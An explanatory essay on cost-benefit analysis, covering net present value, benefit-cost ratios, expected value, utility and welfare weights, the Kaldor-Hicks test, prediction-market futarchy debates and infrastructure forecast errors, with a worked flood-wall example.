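# Cost-benefit analysis as a way to compare the utilities of competing plans

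## What the single figure in a cost-benefit analysis stands for

Cost-benefit analysis gives each plan a single figure, its net benefit, which is the plan's benefits minus its costs, in money. The analyst counts everything the plan would change from the baseline, which is what would happen if nobody adopted any of the plans. Governments use these figures to rank plans for roads, flood defences and regulations, and to decide whether any of them is worth having at all.

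The single figure depends on a good deal of judgement. Stromeyer and Barney's encyclopaedia entry *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2016) identifies the main difficulties as predicting and pricing the effects, choosing a discount rate and allowing for uncertainty. A minister who is given the figure cannot tell from it how those choices were made.

Cost-benefit analysis follows much the same order everywhere. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's handbook for officials who want to spend public money, describes the steps roughly as follows.

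1. List the options. Officials start with a wide list and cut it to about five. "Business as usual" must always be among them.
2. Describe the baseline. Business as usual does not mean that nothing happens. Households and firms go on looking after themselves, and public bodies go on spending their existing budgets. An analyst who paints the baseline too black makes every plan look better than it is.
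3. Forecast what each plan would change over its whole life, which for a road or a new building means sixty years.
4. Value the changes in money. Market prices are the starting point. Where there is no market, analysts estimate willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get the change, from people's behaviour or from surveys.
5. Discount. People generally prefer benefits sooner and costs later, so the analyst shrinks later sums. At the standard British rate of 3.5% a year, £1,000 five years from now counts as £842 today.
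6. Compare the totals, and then bring back in whatever nobody could price.

### Dupuit's canal and the flood law of 1936

The fourth step has the longest history. Poinsot, in *Jules Dupuit (1804–1866)*, traces the method to debates among French state engineers about how to measure public utility, and in particular to Dupuit's work. Dupuit spends much of the relevant essay, *On the Measurement of the Utility of Public Works* (1844), criticizing other people's calculations.

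Some engineers had estimated the utility of the French roads at 500 million francs a year because society paid that much to use them. Dupuit pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a better carriage that halved the cost of haulage would make the roads half as useful. What people pay for a thing is only the minimum it is worth to them. He argued that its utility should be measured by the largest sacrifice each user would make to have it, and that the user's gain is that amount minus the price.

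In Dupuit's example, a town buys 10,000 tons of building stone a year at 20 francs a ton. A canal then brings cheaper stone from a quarry 100 leagues away, and the price falls to 15 francs. The town saves 5 francs on each of the original 10,000 tons, or 50,000 francs. It also buys 20,000 more tons, but nobody would buy these at 20 francs, so the gain on each is between almost nothing and 5 francs. Dupuit valued each batch of the new tons by the tax that would stop people from buying it, and got a total of 46,000 francs. The canal's traffic in stone is therefore worth 96,000 francs a year.

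The usual method, which the engineer Navier had set out in 1832, multiplied all 30,000 tons by the difference in cost between carrying a ton 100 leagues by canal and by road. That comes to 2,610,000 francs, about 27 times as much. In today's terms, Navier used the wrong baseline. Without the canal, nobody would have carted stone 100 leagues, because the town had a quarry four leagues away.

The U.S. Congress wrote this comparison into law in the *Flood Control Act of 1936*, under which the federal government should take part in flood works if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceed the estimated costs. The Act adds a second condition, that "the lives and social security of people are otherwise adversely affected", so Congress did not rely on the sum alone. Within the sum, though, a dollar of benefit counts the same whoever gets it and whoever paid. The best-known defence of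 adding up this way came three years later, from the economist Nicholas Kaldor and from John Hicks's *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939).

### Net value, ratio and average

Three formulas do most of the work. Write Bₜ and Cₜ for the benefits and costs in year t, and r for the discount rate. Net present value is net benefit after discounting:

NPV = Σₜ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

The benefit-cost ratio uses the same ingredients and divides where the first formula subtracts:

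BCR = [Σₜ Bₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ] ÷ [Σₜ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ]

A plan has a positive net present value exactly when its benefit-cost ratio is above one, so both measures give the same result on whether a plan beats the baseline, but they can rank plans differently. Suppose a footbridge costs £1m and brings benefits of £3m, and a road junction costs £10m and brings benefits of £15m, all discounted. The footbridge has the higher ratio (3 against 1.5), but the junction has the higher net present value (£5m against £2m).

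Which measure to trust depends on what else the money could be spent on. If the two schemes compete for one site, and the £9m that the footbridge would save has no use worth more than £9m, the junction is better by £3m. If the council has £10m to spend and ten sites for equally good footbridges, then ten footbridges bring £20m and the junction is a poor use of the money. The ratio is useful for spreading a fixed budget over many small schemes, but it is a bad guide to choosing between rival versions of one scheme.

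Another weakness of the ratio, which the UK government warns its officials about, is that it changes when an analyst relabels an effect. Say that £2m of the junction's £10m cost is lost trade for nearby shops. An analyst who counts that as a negative benefit gets 13 ÷ 8, or about 1.6, instead of 1.5. The net present value stays at £5m. In its handbook, the government also tells officials not to reject proposals for falling below some threshold ratio, and even a ratio under one may be acceptable if a plan has large benefits that nobody can price.

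The third formula deals with uncertainty. If an effect could take several values, the analyst gives each a probability, multiplies and adds:

E[x] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

The single figure is the expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Despite the name, it may not be an outcome anyone expects.

### A town and its flood walls

Suppose a town on a river faces a flood hazard that will prove either high, with probability 0.4, or low, with probability 0.6. The town will learn which in year 10, before any damage occurs. In the baseline, it has no wall and suffers damage with a present value of £300 million if the hazard is high and £60 million if it is low.

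It can build a high wall for 100, which prevents all damage, or a low wall for 50, which prevents 120 of the 300 in damage if the hazard is high and all 60 if the hazard is low.

| Plan | Cost | Net benefit, high hazard (0.4) | Net benefit, low hazard (0.6) | Expected net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High wall | 100 | 300 − 100 = 200 | 60 − 100 = −40 | 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × (−40) = 56 |
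| Low wall | 50 | 120 − 50 = 70 | 60 − 50 = 10 | 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 10 = 34 |

The high wall has the higher expected net benefit, 56 against 34. But if the town builds it, the town will either gain 200 or lose 40, and the loss is more likely.

The choice of summary changes the recommendation here. An analyst who worked from the single most likely case would assume a low hazard, score the high wall at −40 and the low wall at 10, and recommend the low wall. An analyst who ranked the walls by ratio would also recommend the low wall, because it prevents expected damage of 84 for 50, a ratio of 1.68, while the high wall prevents 156 for 100, a ratio of 1.56. The ratio is misleading because the high wall costs only 50 more than the low wall and prevents another 72 of expected damage, a net gain of 22.

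The UK government prefers officials to show each option in absolute terms, with business as usual on its own row. In this format, the town's expected cost is 156 with no wall, 122 with the low wall (50 to build it and an average of 72 in remaining damage) and 100 with the high wall. The differences between the options are the same as before, so the ranking is too.

A third design, a raisable wall, costs 60 and works like the low wall, but in year 10 the town can raise it for a further 60, after which it prevents all damage. Its total cost and protection depend on what the town decides once it knows the hazard, so it has no ready-made row in the table.

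### When adding pounds agrees with adding utility

All of this is measured in money. Dupuit used the word "utility" for the money itself, and he knew that this left out how badly people need things. He imagined a rich man who would give a million for a kilogram of bread and a poor man who, having nothing else to give, would risk his life for it. He thought it hard to say whose hunger was greater. "Political economy only bakes bread for those who can buy it," he wrote. Economists since then have mostly used "utility" for a number that represents how good an outcome is for someone, which need not rise in proportion to money.

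The standard account of such numbers comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the proof in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They made four assumptions about a person's preferences between gambles. The person can compare any two gambles. The comparisons never run in a circle. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. If A is better than B, a gamble with some chance of A, and otherwise some third thing, is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.

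From these it follows that one can give every outcome a number u so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

E[u] = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

A person's utilities come from their preferences. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0. If the person is indifferent between an intermediate outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the intermediate outcome has a utility of 0.7. The values 1 and 0 are arbitrary, like the two fixed points of a temperature scale, so the theorem determines each person's utilities only up to the choice of zero and unit.

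*Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (Gimenez, Keller and Milleret, 2026) gives a toy example in which a computer is in good condition with probability 0.4 and in poor condition with probability 0.6. A working computer is worth €30 and a repair costs €10, so repairing yields €20 for certain, while leaving the computer alone yields an average of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 0 = €12. Utility equals money in this example, so the average amount of money is enough to choose between the two options. In the paper's model of wolf culling in France, each wolf removed brings a fixed gain, and the manager takes a penalty proportional to the probability that the population falls below a critical size. Two forecasts with the same average population can give very different probabilities of that, so the average population is not enough to choose a plan.

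So when does a ranking by summed money match a ranking by summed utility? Suppose a plan is worth xᵢ pounds to person i, with a minus sign for losers, and write λᵢ for the utility that one more pound would bring that person. For small sums the person's utility changes by about λᵢxᵢ, and the total changes by about

λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + …

If λ is the same for everybody, it factors out of the sum, leaving λ × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + …), which is λ times the net benefit. Multiplying every plan's figure by the same positive number does not change how the plans rank.

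The next term in the approximation is ½uᵢ″xᵢ², where uᵢ″, the rate at which λᵢ changes as person i gets richer, is normally negative. When xᵢ is uncertain, the term depends on the average of xᵢ², which equals the square of the average of xᵢ plus its variance. The term therefore normally lowers the estimate of utility more when changes are large or risky.

Ranking plans by net benefit gives the same order as ranking them by total utility when the sums involved are small relative to each person's means, an extra pound is worth about the same to everyone affected, and nobody bears much risk. The two rankings match exactly for every possible set of plans only if each person's utility rises linearly with money, at the same rate for everyone. When these conditions don't hold, the rankings may still agree, for instance if one plan is far ahead of the others, but they aren't guaranteed to.

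The straight-line estimate is accurate for changes that are small relative to a household's money, but not for large ones. If a household has £30,000 and its utility follows the logarithm of its money, a common assumption, the estimate is out by less than 0.2% for a gain of £100. For a loss of £15,000, which a flood could easily cause, it gives only 72% of the actual fall in utility.

The condition that fails most often is that a pound is worth the same to everyone. The UK government's correction is a welfare weight equal to (national median income ÷ the group's median income) raised to the power 1.3. Suppose a plan gives £1,000 to a household on twice the median income and takes £600 from one on half of it. The unweighted gain is £400, but weights of about 0.41 for the richer household and 2.46 for the poorer one turn it into a loss of roughly £1,070. Officials who use the weights must show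 both the weighted and unweighted results.

Adding up pounds without weights is still a choice of weights, because it gives every pound a weight of one. Hicks called equal weights "just one possible system of weights", and compared the problem to taking a temperature with a crowd of thermometers that work on different principles. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves the unit of each person's utility scale open, so someone still has to choose the weights.

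### Gainers, losers and the compensation test

Economists in the 1930s were looking for a way to judge policies without comparing one person's gains with another's losses. According to the encyclopaedia article *Welfare Economics*, their test case was the 1846 repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high. Repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landlords. Roy Harrod had argued that economists could call this a gain for the community only by treating the people affected as in some sense equal, and Lionel Robbins held that they had no justification for doing so. Kaldor replied that no comparison was necessary, because it is enough that the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Hicks adopted the same test, now called the Kaldor-Hicks criterion.

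The town's high wall passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Suppose all the flood damage would fall on the riverside, and the riverside and the hillside each pay half of the wall's cost of 100. The riverside avoids 156 of expected damage and pays 50, so it is 106 better off. The hillside pays 50 and gets nothing. The riverside could give the hillside 50 and still be 56 ahead, which is the net benefit in the table. Under the test, a positive net benefit means that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off.

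The test does not require the riverside to compensate the hillside, though. If it pays nothing, the hillside is 50 worse off and the wall still passes. The riverside's average gain would cover that loss, but there is a 0.6 probability that the hazard proves low and the riverside gains only 10, which is too little to compensate the hillside. A change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement. The Kaldor-Hicks test identifies changes that compensation could turn into Pareto improvements, which is why it is also called the potential Pareto improvement test (Feldman, *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*).

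Kaldor thought that whether the landlords should get any compensation was a political question, outside an economist's competence. Hicks was less comfortable with this, writing that in practice the losers had usually not been compensated and that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He did not think compensation was always due, but he wanted economists to consider each reform together with some scheme for paying the losers, and to count any output lost because of the scheme. He expected many reforms with small gains to fail this test.

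The test also favors gainers with money, since what people can offer depends on what they have. *CBA Generalized*, a critical essay, uses theft as an example. Leaving incentives aside, a thief too poor to pay what the owner would demand fails the test, so the essay argues that the principle endorses forced transfers from poor to rich and never the reverse. "Never" is too strong, because a poor family may well offer more for a winter coat than a rich one would ask for it.

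The test can also contradict itself. Feldman reports that in 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found cases in which a move from one situation to another passes the test, and so does the move back. In an invented example, Adam values a loaf at two points and a bottle of wine at one, and Eve values them the other way round.

- In situation X there are 10 loaves and 4 bottles. Adam has 2 loaves (4 points), and Eve has the other 8 loaves and all the wine (16).
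- In situation Y there are 4 loaves and 10 bottles. Adam has all 4 loaves and 8 bottles (16 points), and Eve has 2 bottles (4).

When we move from X to Y, Adam gains and Eve loses. But Adam could give Eve 7 bottles, which would put her on 18 and leave him on 9, and both would be better off than in X. So Y is an improvement on X by this test. When we move from Y to X, Eve gains and Adam loses. But Eve could give Adam 7 loaves, which would put him on 18 and leave her on 9, and both would be better off than in Y. So X is also an improvement on Y. Scitovsky therefore required that a change pass the test and its reversal fail it.

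Adding money gains across people can produce contradictions when a plan changes the mix of goods and, with it, their relative prices. Feldman lists conditions that rule this out, and the main one is that relative prices stay the same, which cost-benefit studies usually assume. The assumption is fair for the flood wall, since a wall in one town will hardly change the price of bread relative to other goods. But Kaldor introduced the compensation test with the repeal of the Corn Laws, which was meant to change the price of bread, so his example is one of those where the test is least safe.

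## Forecasting what each plan would change

A plan's effects are the difference between a forecast in which the town carries out the plan, such as building the wall, and a baseline forecast in which it builds nothing. Each plan on the shortlist needs its own forecast, but the baseline is the same for all of them.

Comparing towns that have a wall with towns that don't can give a badly wrong forecast of what a wall will do. Suppose every town in a region faces either the high or the low hazard from the flood example, and all the high-hazard towns have built the low wall while the low-hazard towns have built nothing. The towns with a wall then suffer damage of 180, because the wall prevents 120 of the 300 they would otherwise suffer. The towns without a wall suffer 60. An analyst who compares the two groups will conclude that a wall adds 120 to the damage, when each wall actually prevents 120.

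Statisticians write E[damage | wall] for the average damage in places that have a wall, and E[damage | do(wall)] for the average damage if someone built walls regardless of the circumstances that usually lead to them. Cost-benefit analysis needs the second figure. The two differ whenever the reasons for adopting a plan also affect the outcome, as the hazard does here.

### Betting on what a plan will do

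This distinction is central to a long-running argument about prediction markets. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in 1999 that organisations use betting markets to advise on decisions. He later used the name "futarchy" for a form of government based on this idea, in which citizens vote on how to measure welfare and the government adopts the policies that bettors expect to raise it.

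A town deciding on a flood wall could open one market for each plan, with contracts that pay out according to the town's later losses. If the town doesn't adopt a plan, the operator cancels every bet in that plan's market and refunds the money. Traders therefore care only about what happens if the plan goes ahead, so the price is a forecast of the town's losses under that plan. People who know something useful have a reason to bet on it, an incentive that an official forecaster can't easily reproduce.

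The problem is that the price estimates E[losses | adopted], the expected losses given that the plan is adopted. Hanson knew this early on and listed "decision selection bias" among the potential problems in *Conditional Markets*, a set of conference slides. The 2015 online essay *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same objection. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, set off the recent dispute.

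Dynomight imagines that Tesla's board is thinking of firing Elon Musk, and that there are two markets in the share price, one conditional on firing him and one on keeping him. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If the chair fires Musk, the rumour is probably true, and the chair may go on to damage the company. The price conditional on firing is therefore low, even though every trader thinks that firing Musk would, by itself, raise the share price.

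Letting a market choose the plan, so that nobody's private motives affect the decision, can still favor the worse plan. Dynomight shows this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The operator flips whichever coin has the higher price at the close, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. A trader should pay more for coin B, even though it is less likely to land heads. If B always lands tails, other people will probably find out and sell, the price will fall, and the trader will get a refund. If B always lands heads, the trader collects $1.

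Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts fixes this. Suppose the operator cancels all bets if the final price is below some cutoff. Two traders might agree about how likely the price is to reach the cutoff and what will happen if it does, but disagree about what the plan would do if the price falls short. Any contract is worth the same to both of them, because bets are always refunded in the cases they disagree about. They will therefore offer the same price even though they disagree about how good the plan is.

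Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, then ran the coin market. The site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, reports that traders quickly pushed coin B up to 90%. Its writer found the set-up artificial because real decisions rarely come with exactly known odds and a scheduled time when the truth is revealed.

Hanson accepts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the price was badly biased, and he attributes the bias to the order of events, in which traders set a price, then information arrives, then someone decides. In Bailey's market, everyone was to learn the truth about coin B a day before the close, so the prices would be correct by the time of the decision. The rule then leads to a good decision, which is to flip B if B is the heads coin and A otherwise. This gives heads about 84% of the time (59% + 41% × 60%).

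Dynomight's next version is harder to dismiss. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the operator reveals coin B's nature. Half the time, then, the market closes before anyone knows. If the rule flips B in those cases, a contract on B is worth

0.59 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74

because the trader gets a refund only when B has turned out to be the tails coin. With a one-point gap between the coins the mistake is cheap. But the same sum gives 0.62 for a trick coin with only a 45% chance of heads, so the price would still be above coin A's 0.60, and half the time the rule would flip a 45% coin in preference to a 60% one. Some of Dynomight's readers hoped that distorted prices would at least leave the best option on top. Here they don't.

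Hanson's remedy for this case is to hold a market just before each moment when a decision could be made, with "wait" as one of the options. He also wants insiders to be free to trade and the timing of decisions to be clear. *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which the board knows a company's exact value under its present chief executive and under a new one, while traders know only the range of possible values for each. Market prices then favor keeping the chief executive, even though the traders' own information favors a replacement. Hanson built the example as a worst case, and found the problem rare when he varied the relation between the two values. He also suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that would otherwise go through. This makes the forecast for leaving things alone more reliable, but he notes that the forecast for adopting a change can still be biased.

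*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that traders can create the bias without any insiders. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars, which would do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that only a prosperous country would approve the bull, approval is a sign of prosperity, so contracts conditional on approval trade high and the bull gets built. Deciding a few cases by coin flip hardly helps. If prosperity makes approval 90% likely, settling 5% of decisions by coin flip lowers that to 88%.

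If the final price already contains everything anybody knows, traders learn nothing from approval, and the conditional forecast matches the causal one. The bull example works only if traders have scattered, noisy information that they haven't finished pooling. The essayist's empirical evidence is thin. It comes from Ford's internal markets of the mid-2000s, where traders were far too optimistic about car features that were trading at low prices. Selection bias could explain this, since a feature that management bothers to test probably has some merit. But Ford may simply have cancelled some of those markets, a possibility raised by the economists who studied them.

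An ordinary forecaster doesn't face cancelled bets and can answer the causal question directly. But the forecaster's data come from places that chose their plans for a reason, which can introduce the same bias. A randomised trial removes this bias because chance decides who gets the plan. Governments won't assign flood walls at random, so the analyst has to find out why earlier towns built theirs and compare towns facing similar hazards.

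### The most likely value and the expected value

Even a properly causal forecast has to be reduced to a single number, which could be the most likely value or the expected value. In its 2026 handbook, the UK government defines the central estimate as the most likely value of a cost or benefit, but says that officials may sometimes use an expected value instead. The model summary table in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), published four months later, has columns headed "Expected values and key uncertainties". An official could reasonably be unsure which of the two to use.

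The choice matters in the flood example because the most likely value favours the low wall and the expected value favours the high one. The most likely value leaves out the 300 of damage from a high hazard because that hazard, with a probability of 0.4, is less likely than not.

The gap between the most likely value and the expected value gets wider when an analyst adds up many items. Suppose a project has ten parts, each of which will cost £10 million with probability 0.7 or £20 million with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Adding up the most likely costs gives £100 million, but the project will cost that little only if all ten parts cost £10 million, which has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3%. Unlike most likely values, expected values can be added reliably, so the project's expected cost is ten times £13 million, or £130 million. That is also the most likely total,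 because the most likely number of £20 million parts is three.

Construction costs tend to be skewed toward overruns, since a job can overrun by 100% but can hardly come in 100% under. Honest, careful estimates of each item can therefore still add up to a total that is nearly always too low.

The reason for using the most likely value is that expected values need probabilities, which the government's handbook calls "challenging and subjective" to estimate. That is a fair point, but naming the most likely value also requires a judgement about probabilities, and a rough figure for the bad case is usually better than leaving it out.

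### How infrastructure forecasts have turned out

Forecasts for a road or railway can be checked once it opens. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) did this for 2,062 public investments of eight types. They compared the cost estimated at the time of the decision to build with the construction cost at completion, adjusted for inflation. They compared forecast benefits with those in the first year of operation, measured in the planners' own unit, which for transport is traffic. They had cost figures for 1,603 projects and benefit figures for 786, but both for only 327.

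If forecasters made only random errors, the ratio of actual to forecast values would average about 1. It doesn't for costs, and for several types it doesn't for benefits either. The last column below is the benefit ratio divided by the cost ratio, which gives the share of a forecast benefit-cost ratio that would remain after average errors.

| Type of project | Actual ÷ forecast cost | Actual ÷ forecast first-year benefits | Share of the forecast benefit-cost ratio that survives |
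| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Power plants, buildings, bridges and roads | 1.24 to 1.36 | 0.94 to 0.99 | roughly 0.7 to 0.8 |

With average errors, a railway with a forecast ratio of 2.0 ends up with a ratio of 2.0 × 0.66 ÷ 1.40, or about 0.94, so its benefits fall slightly short of its costs. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that typical forecast ratios are between about 50% and 200% too high. That range fits the first four rows better than the last.

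Some of these figures are less reliable than others. The cost ratio for bus rapid transit is based on six projects. For dams, Flyvbjerg and Bester give an overrun of 85% in their text but 96% in their table. They used projects for which they could get data, so their sample isn't random. Because so few projects have both cost and benefit data, the last column combines averages from largely different groups of projects. If cost overruns and traffic shortfalls tend to occur in the same projects, or in different ones, the average of the true ratios will differ from the ratio of the averages.

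Some of the shortfall arises because governments tend to build the projects with the best forecasts, and errors in a project's favour make its forecast look better.

### Do bad forecasts mean bad projects?

Flyvbjerg and Bester go further than saying that the forecasts were wrong. They argue that such errors are likely to lead governments into investments with negative net benefits. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, objects that their data can't support this. Välilä, who is also employed at the European Investment Bank, lists what would have to be true before errors in construction cost and first-year traffic could stand in for errors in a benefit-cost ratio:

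1. Running and maintaining the project costs nothing.
2. The project has no effects outside markets, such as noise or pollution.
3. Market prices measure the true costs to society.
4. Users' benefits are proportional to the amount of use.
5. The error in forecasting users' benefits equals the error in forecasting use.
6. Use stays at its first-year level for the project's whole life, or grows just fast enough to offset discounting.
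7. The project brings no wider benefits to the economy.

No real railway meets all of these conditions. Dupuit had already worked out why condition 4 fails. In his canal example, the stone that the town was already buying made up a third of the traffic but brought more than half of the benefit, so losing the other two thirds would have cut the benefit by less than half. Users who stay away are often the ones who had least to gain, and in those cases the benefit falls by a smaller percentage than the traffic.

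Flyvbjerg and Bester's answer on condition 6 is that projects that open with too little traffic tend to stay that way, and the growth planners expect in later years often doesn't happen.

Välilä's more basic objection is that the ratio of actual to forecast values doesn't show whether a project's benefits exceed its costs. A project can cost more and carry fewer people than forecast and still be well worth having. To see how often this might happen, he simulated projects using the average ratios across the eight types, 1.43 for costs and 0.83 for benefits. He assumed a life of 25 years, a discount rate between 4% and 10%, and forecast first-year benefits between 10% and 50% of forecast construction cost. Of 1,000 random draws, 87.5% had a positive net present value. With the ratios for bus rapid transit, the type with the worst errors, 51% did.

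These percentages depend heavily on the range Välilä chose for first-year benefits. With average errors, a project breaks even if its forecast benefit-cost ratio was 1.43 ÷ 0.83, or about 1.7. In the middle of his ranges, with first-year benefits at 30% of cost and a discount rate of 7%, the forecast ratio is about 3.5, so most of his simulated projects have plenty of room for error. He says that long-lived major infrastructure may well have first-year benefits below 10% of its cost, and those projects are most at risk of not breaking even. He is right that the data don't show that typical projects destroy value, but his simulations don't show that they are worthwhile either. That would take complete cost-benefit analyses done after the event, which are rare.

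Välilä defends the claim that the projects were better than nothing. Choosing between rival plans is more demanding. A railway with a true benefit-cost ratio of 1.2 is worth building if the alternative is to do nothing, but a forecast ratio of 2.5 may have led planners to choose it over a bus scheme with a true ratio of 1.8. Forecasting errors put plans in the wrong order when they differ between types of plan, and the table shows large differences.

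### Regulations tend to err the other way

The pattern changes when the plan is a rule for other people to follow. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts for 28 regulations with later studies of what the rules actually cost. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 and too low for only 3.

Regulators overestimated total costs mostly because they overestimated how much the rules would change. They got the baseline wrong, or some firms didn't comply. A rule that cuts less pollution than forecast costs less, but it also does less good, so the benefit forecasts were probably too high as well. For rules from the US environmental and workplace safety agencies, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the cost of cutting pollution by one ton, were often accurate, and were too low about as often as too high. Rules that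 work through economic incentives were an exception. Regulators consistently overestimated their unit costs, because firms that can choose how to comply find cheaper ways that the forecaster hadn't thought of.

Harrington's later review, *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006), again found that both costs and benefits had been overestimated, with no clear bias in the ratio between them. Both studies cover only rules that someone examined afterwards.

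A town might compare a flood wall with a rule that new riverside houses must have raised floors. The raw forecasts probably understate the wall's cost and may well overstate the rule's, so comparing the plans on these forecasts favours the wall.

### Correcting a forecast with the record of earlier ones

Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend that forecasters use the record directly, by a method called reference class forecasting. A project team normally works from the inside, listing the tasks and pricing each one. Reference class forecasting starts from how similar projects turned out:

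1. Pick a group of finished projects similar to the new one, large enough to be informative.
2. For each, divide the actual cost by the cost that planners forecast when the decision was made, and put the results in order.
3. Apply those ratios to the new project's own estimate, to get a range of likely costs.
4. Adjust for ways in which the new project really does differ from the group, if there is good evidence for them.

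Suppose a team estimates that a bridge will cost £50 million, and that ten comparable bridges had ratios of final to estimated cost of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.6. The average ratio is 1.4, so the expected cost is £70 million. Nine of the ten ratios were 1.9 or less, so a budget of £95 million has about a 90% chance of being enough. The same steps work for traffic or building time. The UK government's handbook describes a simpler way to get the 90% figure for a road, in which officials rank comparable roads by final cost and use the cost of the one nine tenths of the way up. That method needs roads of similar size, whereas ratios allow long roads to be compared with short ones.

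The first step, choosing a group of past projects for comparison, is the difficult one. A narrow group resembles the new project more closely but contains fewer cases, and the group for bus rapid transit has only six. A team that wants its project approved can also manipulate the choice. The method corrects honest optimism better than deliberate understatement.

Evidence on the method's accuracy is encouraging but limited. Among the evaluations Flyvbjerg and Bester cite in its favour, Batselier and Vanhoucke's *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016) used data from real projects and found that the method beat the usual techniques on both cost and duration. An early official use went less well. In 2004, consultants put the cost of Edinburgh's new tram line at about £400 million, a figure meant to have only a one in five chance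 of being exceeded. The line opened ten years later, shorter than planned, at about £776 million. A single case can't refute a one in five chance, but the method gave the city no warning of an overrun that large. The estimate was still closer than the promoters' own figure of £320 million.

British officials must make a similar but cruder correction for "optimism bias", the government's term for the tendency to underestimate costs and durations and overestimate benefits. The government tells them to adjust for it at the outset, using their own organisation's average past errors where they have them. For those without such records, HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* supplies standard percentages. The upper figures for capital cost are 24% for standard buildings, 44% for standard civil engineering, 66% for non-standard civil engineering and 200% for equipment and development.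 These are the average past errors in estimates made early in planning, so a project that overruns by the average amount will use up the whole adjustment.

The adjustment shrinks as officials deal with specific risks. In a worked example from HM Treasury, a £100 million engineering project starts with an adjustment of 66%, or £66 million. Officials find a risk that would add £30 million, and spend £10 million to prevent it. The project's cost rises to £110 million and the adjustment falls to £36 million, so the total drops from £166 million to £146 million.

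The standard table has figures for capital costs, building time and the running costs of outsourced services, but none for benefits. This omission is serious for railways, where the 34% shortfall in traffic lowers the benefit-cost ratio about as much as the 40% cost overrun. An official with no records of past benefits is likely to correct the cost estimate and leave the benefit estimate too high.

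Adding the same percentage to every plan's costs can change the ranking, because it adds more money to the more expensive plan. The example's costs of 100 for the high wall and 50 for the low one are already adjusted. If they had been raw estimates, a uniform 44% increase would raise them to 144 and 72. The high wall prevents 156 of expected damage and the low wall 84, so each would have an expected net benefit of 12. The switching value, at which the preferred plan changes, is therefore a 44% overrun, which is also the Treasury's upper figure for standard civil engineering. At 66%, the high wall loses 10 and the low wall gains 1. So whether the town should prefer the high wall would depend on which category in the Treasury's table its engineers put the walls in.

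## Putting different outcomes on one money scale

A forecast lists changes in different units. The town's wall would prevent flood damage, which is measured in pounds, but it might also save lives, block the view of the river and make people who live uphill pay part of the cost. To combine these changes into one sum of money, the analyst has to decide how to weigh different kinds of outcome, different people and different dates against each other. Any of these decisions can change which wall ranks first.

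### Prices, behaviour, surveys and life satisfaction

For things that people buy and sell, the market price is a reasonable measure of what one more unit is worth, but in some cases it needs correcting. The fuel tax that a builder pays is a cost to the builder but income to the government, so society loses only the price before tax. The price of coal leaves out the harm that its smoke does to other people.

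People buy river views as part of a house, and analysts who use revealed preference estimate the value of a view from these purchases. If homes with a view sell for £20,000 more than homes that are otherwise the same, the view is worth about £20,000 to buyers. But riverside homes may also be older, prettier or closer to good schools, and the estimate will wrongly include the effect of any difference the analyst fails to measure. The same bias makes flood walls look harmful when flood-prone towns are the ones that build them. The method also relies on buyers knowing what they are getting. If they don't know that a street floods, its house prices won't reflect what they would pay to stay dry.

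Some losses don't affect anyone's behaviour. A person in Leeds may mind about seabirds dying in Alaska without ever going there, and the only way to put a figure on this is to ask, a method called stated preference. The answers can barely change with the size of the benefit. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked people what their household would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Three groups were told that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. If the first answer meant that each bird was worth 4 cents to a household, households would pay $8,000 to save 200,000 birds.

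Exxon funded that research while it faced claims over its Alaskan oil spill, so it had an interest in discrediting the method. Later researchers have usually found that people offer to pay more for larger benefits, though seldom in proportion.

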